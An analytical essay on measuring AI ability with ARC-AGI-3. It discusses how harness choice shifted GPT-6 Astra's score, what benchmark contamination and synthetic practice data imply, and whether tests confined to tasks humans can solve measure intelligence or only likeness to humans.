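The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with what the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, on the same set of private games. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game.

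The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own results for Astra support OpenAI's point that the interface matters.

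Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, offer a principle for deciding which score to use. They separate the task from the interface, and allow any interface that neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Some people with locked-in syndrome seem unconscious until someone realises that they can spell out words by blinking, and it would be absurd to measure their intelligence by what they could say aloud. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore define an agent's score as the highest it reaches under any configuration of timing and resolution:

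U(π, M, Θ) = the maximum, over every configuration θ in Θ, of π's score on the tasks M, given unlimited time.

A measured score tends to underestimate an agent's ability, because a tester can never be sure of having tried the best configuration. But a long search for the right interface can also inflate the score, since the search may train the agent and the best of many noisy results is partly luck. If 20 interfaces were equally good and each score had a random error of about 5 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 9 points on average.

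By this principle, 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do, provided that the adapter contains nothing about the games. The adapter's known functions concern memory, and the human participants could all remember their earlier reasoning. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, because the Standard harness is the same for every model. It would be a mistake to compare one model's adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW notes that its own launch coverage, among others, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

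Some harnesses add information about the task. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The researchers had developed their harness on a few public games, and the foundation concludes that such specialized help does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. An interface that only removes an obstacle should help in most games, including ones its designers have never seen, so a tester can check a harness by trying it on unfamiliar games.

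Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human in 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt describes this as "effectively reaching human parity". Under the scoring rule, a score of 99.9% is better than parity with an average participant, because about half of those who complete a level need more actions than the baseline, and those who never complete it score nothing there. But this advantage is only in the number of actions. The adapter run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each success.

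### How long novelty lasts

An environment stops being new once developers can prepare for it. ARC-AGI-1 kept its answers private and made every task different, which ruled out simple memorisation. However, when the ARC Prize Foundation checked Google's Gemini 3, it found that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

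This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC data, though not that it had seen the private tasks, since the colours also appear in the public ones. The foundation suspects a less direct kind of preparation, in which a developer has a model write and solve new puzzles of the same type, checks the answers automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model has probably practised something similar to any given private task. Chollet had wanted tasks for which new data would be hard to generate, but this protection weakened once models could write such tasks themselves.

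Developers also have good reason to prepare for ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI results for their models in 2025. The winners of that year's competition openly used artificially generated data and further training during the test to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to prevent models from memorising solutions. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation never ranks models by their results on the public games, where a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100%. These measures work as long as the private games don't leak, but they cannot stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar games.

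The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months could therefore come from greater general ability, practice with this kind of game, or both. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. That looks more like working out a game than recalling it, but a model could also learn to do this by practising on similar games. Testing models on games with different controls and no grid would help to separate the two explanations, because most of a general skill should carry over to the new format.

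### Whether such tests measure likeness to humans

A test that uses only environments people can solve leaves out everything people are bad at. Suppose people can solve 100 of 200 candidate environments. Agent A solves 50 of those 100 and 90 of the rest, while agent B solves 60 and 10. B scores higher on the environments that people can solve (60% to 50%), but A scores higher on all 200 (70% to 35%). A test limited to environments that people can solve may therefore measure likeness to humans more than intelligence.

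Chollet accepts that his measure is centred on humans and argues that it has to be. He describes human intelligence as specialised, much like the human body, which can run, climb and swim but would be useless on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle puzzles about two-dimensional space well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. He infers from this, and from the No Free Lunch theorem, that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. He thinks we can currently assess it in a meaningful way only on the tasks that matter to humans, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale.

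The theorem does not settle the matter, because it does not apply to Legg and Hutter's unequal weights. But those weights also favour a particular range of tasks, so their scale still depends on such a choice, though it is less centred on humans. Chollet's choice is easier to justify to people who want to know whether a machine can do what they do than as a measure of intelligence in general. A high score is more informative than a low one, because a low score might mean only that the agent is good at other tasks.

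Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose defining a task abstractly, without reference to any species, and then looking for an interface for each kind of agent, even if this only confirms that a flea cannot solve sudokus. The search gets harder as the tester knows less. It is easiest when the tester knows the agent, what it finds rewarding, which channel to use, and the right speed and resolution. In the hardest case, the tester knows none of these and first has to discover whether there is an agent at all. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test able to assess any possible agent in the physical world in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea, but that universal tests may be feasible in more limited settings.

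Chollet notes that many other animals, especially other primates, share core knowledge, so a test based on it might work for some of them too. An ape could in principle play a simple touch-screen game about moving objects, but it would have no reason to care about completing a level, so the tester would still have to reward it with fruit.
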